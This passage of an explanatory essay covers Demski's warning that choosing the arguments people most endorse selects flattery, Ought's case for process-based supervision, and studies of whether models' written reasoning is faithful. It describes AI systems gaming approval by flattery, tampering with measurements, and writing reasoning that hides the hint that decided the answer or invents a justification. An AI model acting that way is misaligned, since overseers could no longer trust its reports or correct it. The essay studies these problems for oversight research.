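He admits he is vague about how this would happen, but a simple example makes it plausible. Suppose a program can produce 10,000 arguments for hiring Harding, and ten of them work by flattering the manager, who finds those ten more convincing than any honest argument. The program has a 0.1% chance of choosing flattery if it picks an argument at random, but it will choose flattery every time if it picks the argument she would endorse most.

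Demski suggests that people could at least "quantilize" endorsement, which roughly means choosing at random from the options that score well instead of taking the top one. If the program chose at random from the 500 most convincing arguments, it would pick flattery 2% of the time, and the manager would usually miss the best honest argument.

He proposes legitimacy as a better target, meaning the reasoning people ought to endorse, whether or not they do. The many possible signs he lists include valid logic, a lack of any agenda, survival of attempts to disprove the argument, and a method that has worked in many other cases. People can check some of these signs without asking whether anyone approves, so the signs could also help break the weird loop. He doesn't expect a simple theory of legitimacy, but he hopes that people and AI systems could start with a roughly right idea of it and correct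 their mistakes together, like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere near the middle.

One commenter replied that equally reasonable starting points could lead to incompatible results, because people disagree about how to settle conflicts between their values, and the same person may hold conflicting views about it. The commenter advised making gradual choices that seem legitimate at the time. This is sensible, but it may not prevent a bad result, since the company's six filters also seemed reasonable one at a time.

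Another commenter wanted to use legitimacy to decide what one part of a system may pass to another, so that one part could examine a dangerous argument without it influencing the rest. A third suggestion was that reasoning becomes more legitimate the more of it people do. Stich and Nisbett's work on the gambler makes this hard to accept, because a longer conversation with a professor who defends a bad rule could leave the gambler more attached to it.

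How far Demski's argument applies to Ought depends on how its software learns. If the software scores possible steps by how strongly people would endorse them and always picks the highest-scoring one, it does exactly what Demski warns against. The argument applies less if the software imitates steps people have already taken, because it then isn't searching for the ones they would like best.

### Supervising steps or results

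Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) restates the fourth premise as a choice between two ways of building AI systems. In a process-based system, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust the whole system at once to improve the final result.

Ought pointed out that people often trust a process before they have seen it succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists have no list of true ages to check their dates for the first stone tools against, but they trust those dates because they can explain how they dated the sediment around the tools.

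Ought gave two reasons for supervising the process rather than the results. Results may arrive too late to learn from, as with policies that take decades to work. A capable system might also learn to make the measured results look good without achieving what people wanted, for instance by tampering with the measurements. Demski's argument shows that people's approval can be gamed too, so the second reason holds only to the extent that they can notice a bad step.

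In 2022, Ought conceded that the history of machine learning was one of "outcomes winning". In computer vision and language processing, researchers had replaced structured systems with systems trained as a whole. Ought thought developers would always be tempted to do this, because adjusting all the parts together nearly always improves whatever they are measuring. But the parts then stop having separate jobs that anyone can understand.

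The idea had some success in mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained on feedback about individual steps was much more reliable at judging solutions than one trained on final answers. OpenAI did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics, where it is often harder to say whether a single step is right. Researchers have kept working on related ideas, and process-based supervision is now also called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), according to a January 2025 note in *Thoughts on process based supervision*.

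### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks rather like what Ought wanted. But developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success without requiring anyone to approve the steps. If the written steps don't show how a model reached its answer, someone could endorse all of them and still know little about the actual process. This is the problem of veridicality again, which AI researchers usually call faithfulness.

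*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three requirements for written reasoning. The reasoning has to determine the answer, it has to include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing it has to change the answer. A note from the manager about references would fail the second requirement if Harding's charm had also influenced her. It would fail the third if she would have chosen him whatever she wrote.

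Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The paper concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still far from perfect.

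Leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava's argument that the reasoning may simply be incomplete, because a model can write only so much. Ericsson and Simon regarded people's reports as incomplete for a similar reason. But an incomplete record helps little if it omits what decided the answer.

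Some written reasoning is made up, which is worse than being incomplete. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. In some cases, the model had invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, and nothing in the text revealed this.

A model's written reasoning seems more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem requires more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tended to reach answers without relying on their written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without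 it, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to make a prediction. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

People may also misread reasoning that did affect the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time, had the model write the later sentence again, and counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed. Readers then saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the only one that had influenced it.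 They also saw what the model wrote when that sentence was missing.

The 80 participants, all with university degrees, each answered 50 questions and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants who took longer over a question did no better on it, and neither did those with a scientific background or more experience of AI. Even the most popular answer to each question was right 40% of the time.

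In one example, a model had to work out how far James runs in a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader would naturally pick the one that gives the length of each sprint. When the researchers deleted the sentence with the length, the model could still find the length in the original question, but without the remark about breaking the problem down, it began to write about what to find first.

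The test therefore measures what changes the next sentence, which may not change the final answer. The questions were school mathematics problems that both models always got right, so the written steps may have mattered less than they would on harder problems. Readers were also right much more often on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8% of the time) than on reasoning from Qwen3-32B (20.9%, which is worse than guessing).

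Levy and colleagues conclude that these models use language very differently from people, but their experiment didn't include any human reasoning for comparison. Researchers can delete a sentence from a model's reasoning and run the model again from the same point. They can't do that with the manager's reasoning, so we don't know how often a reader would pick the right sentence from a recording of her thinking aloud.
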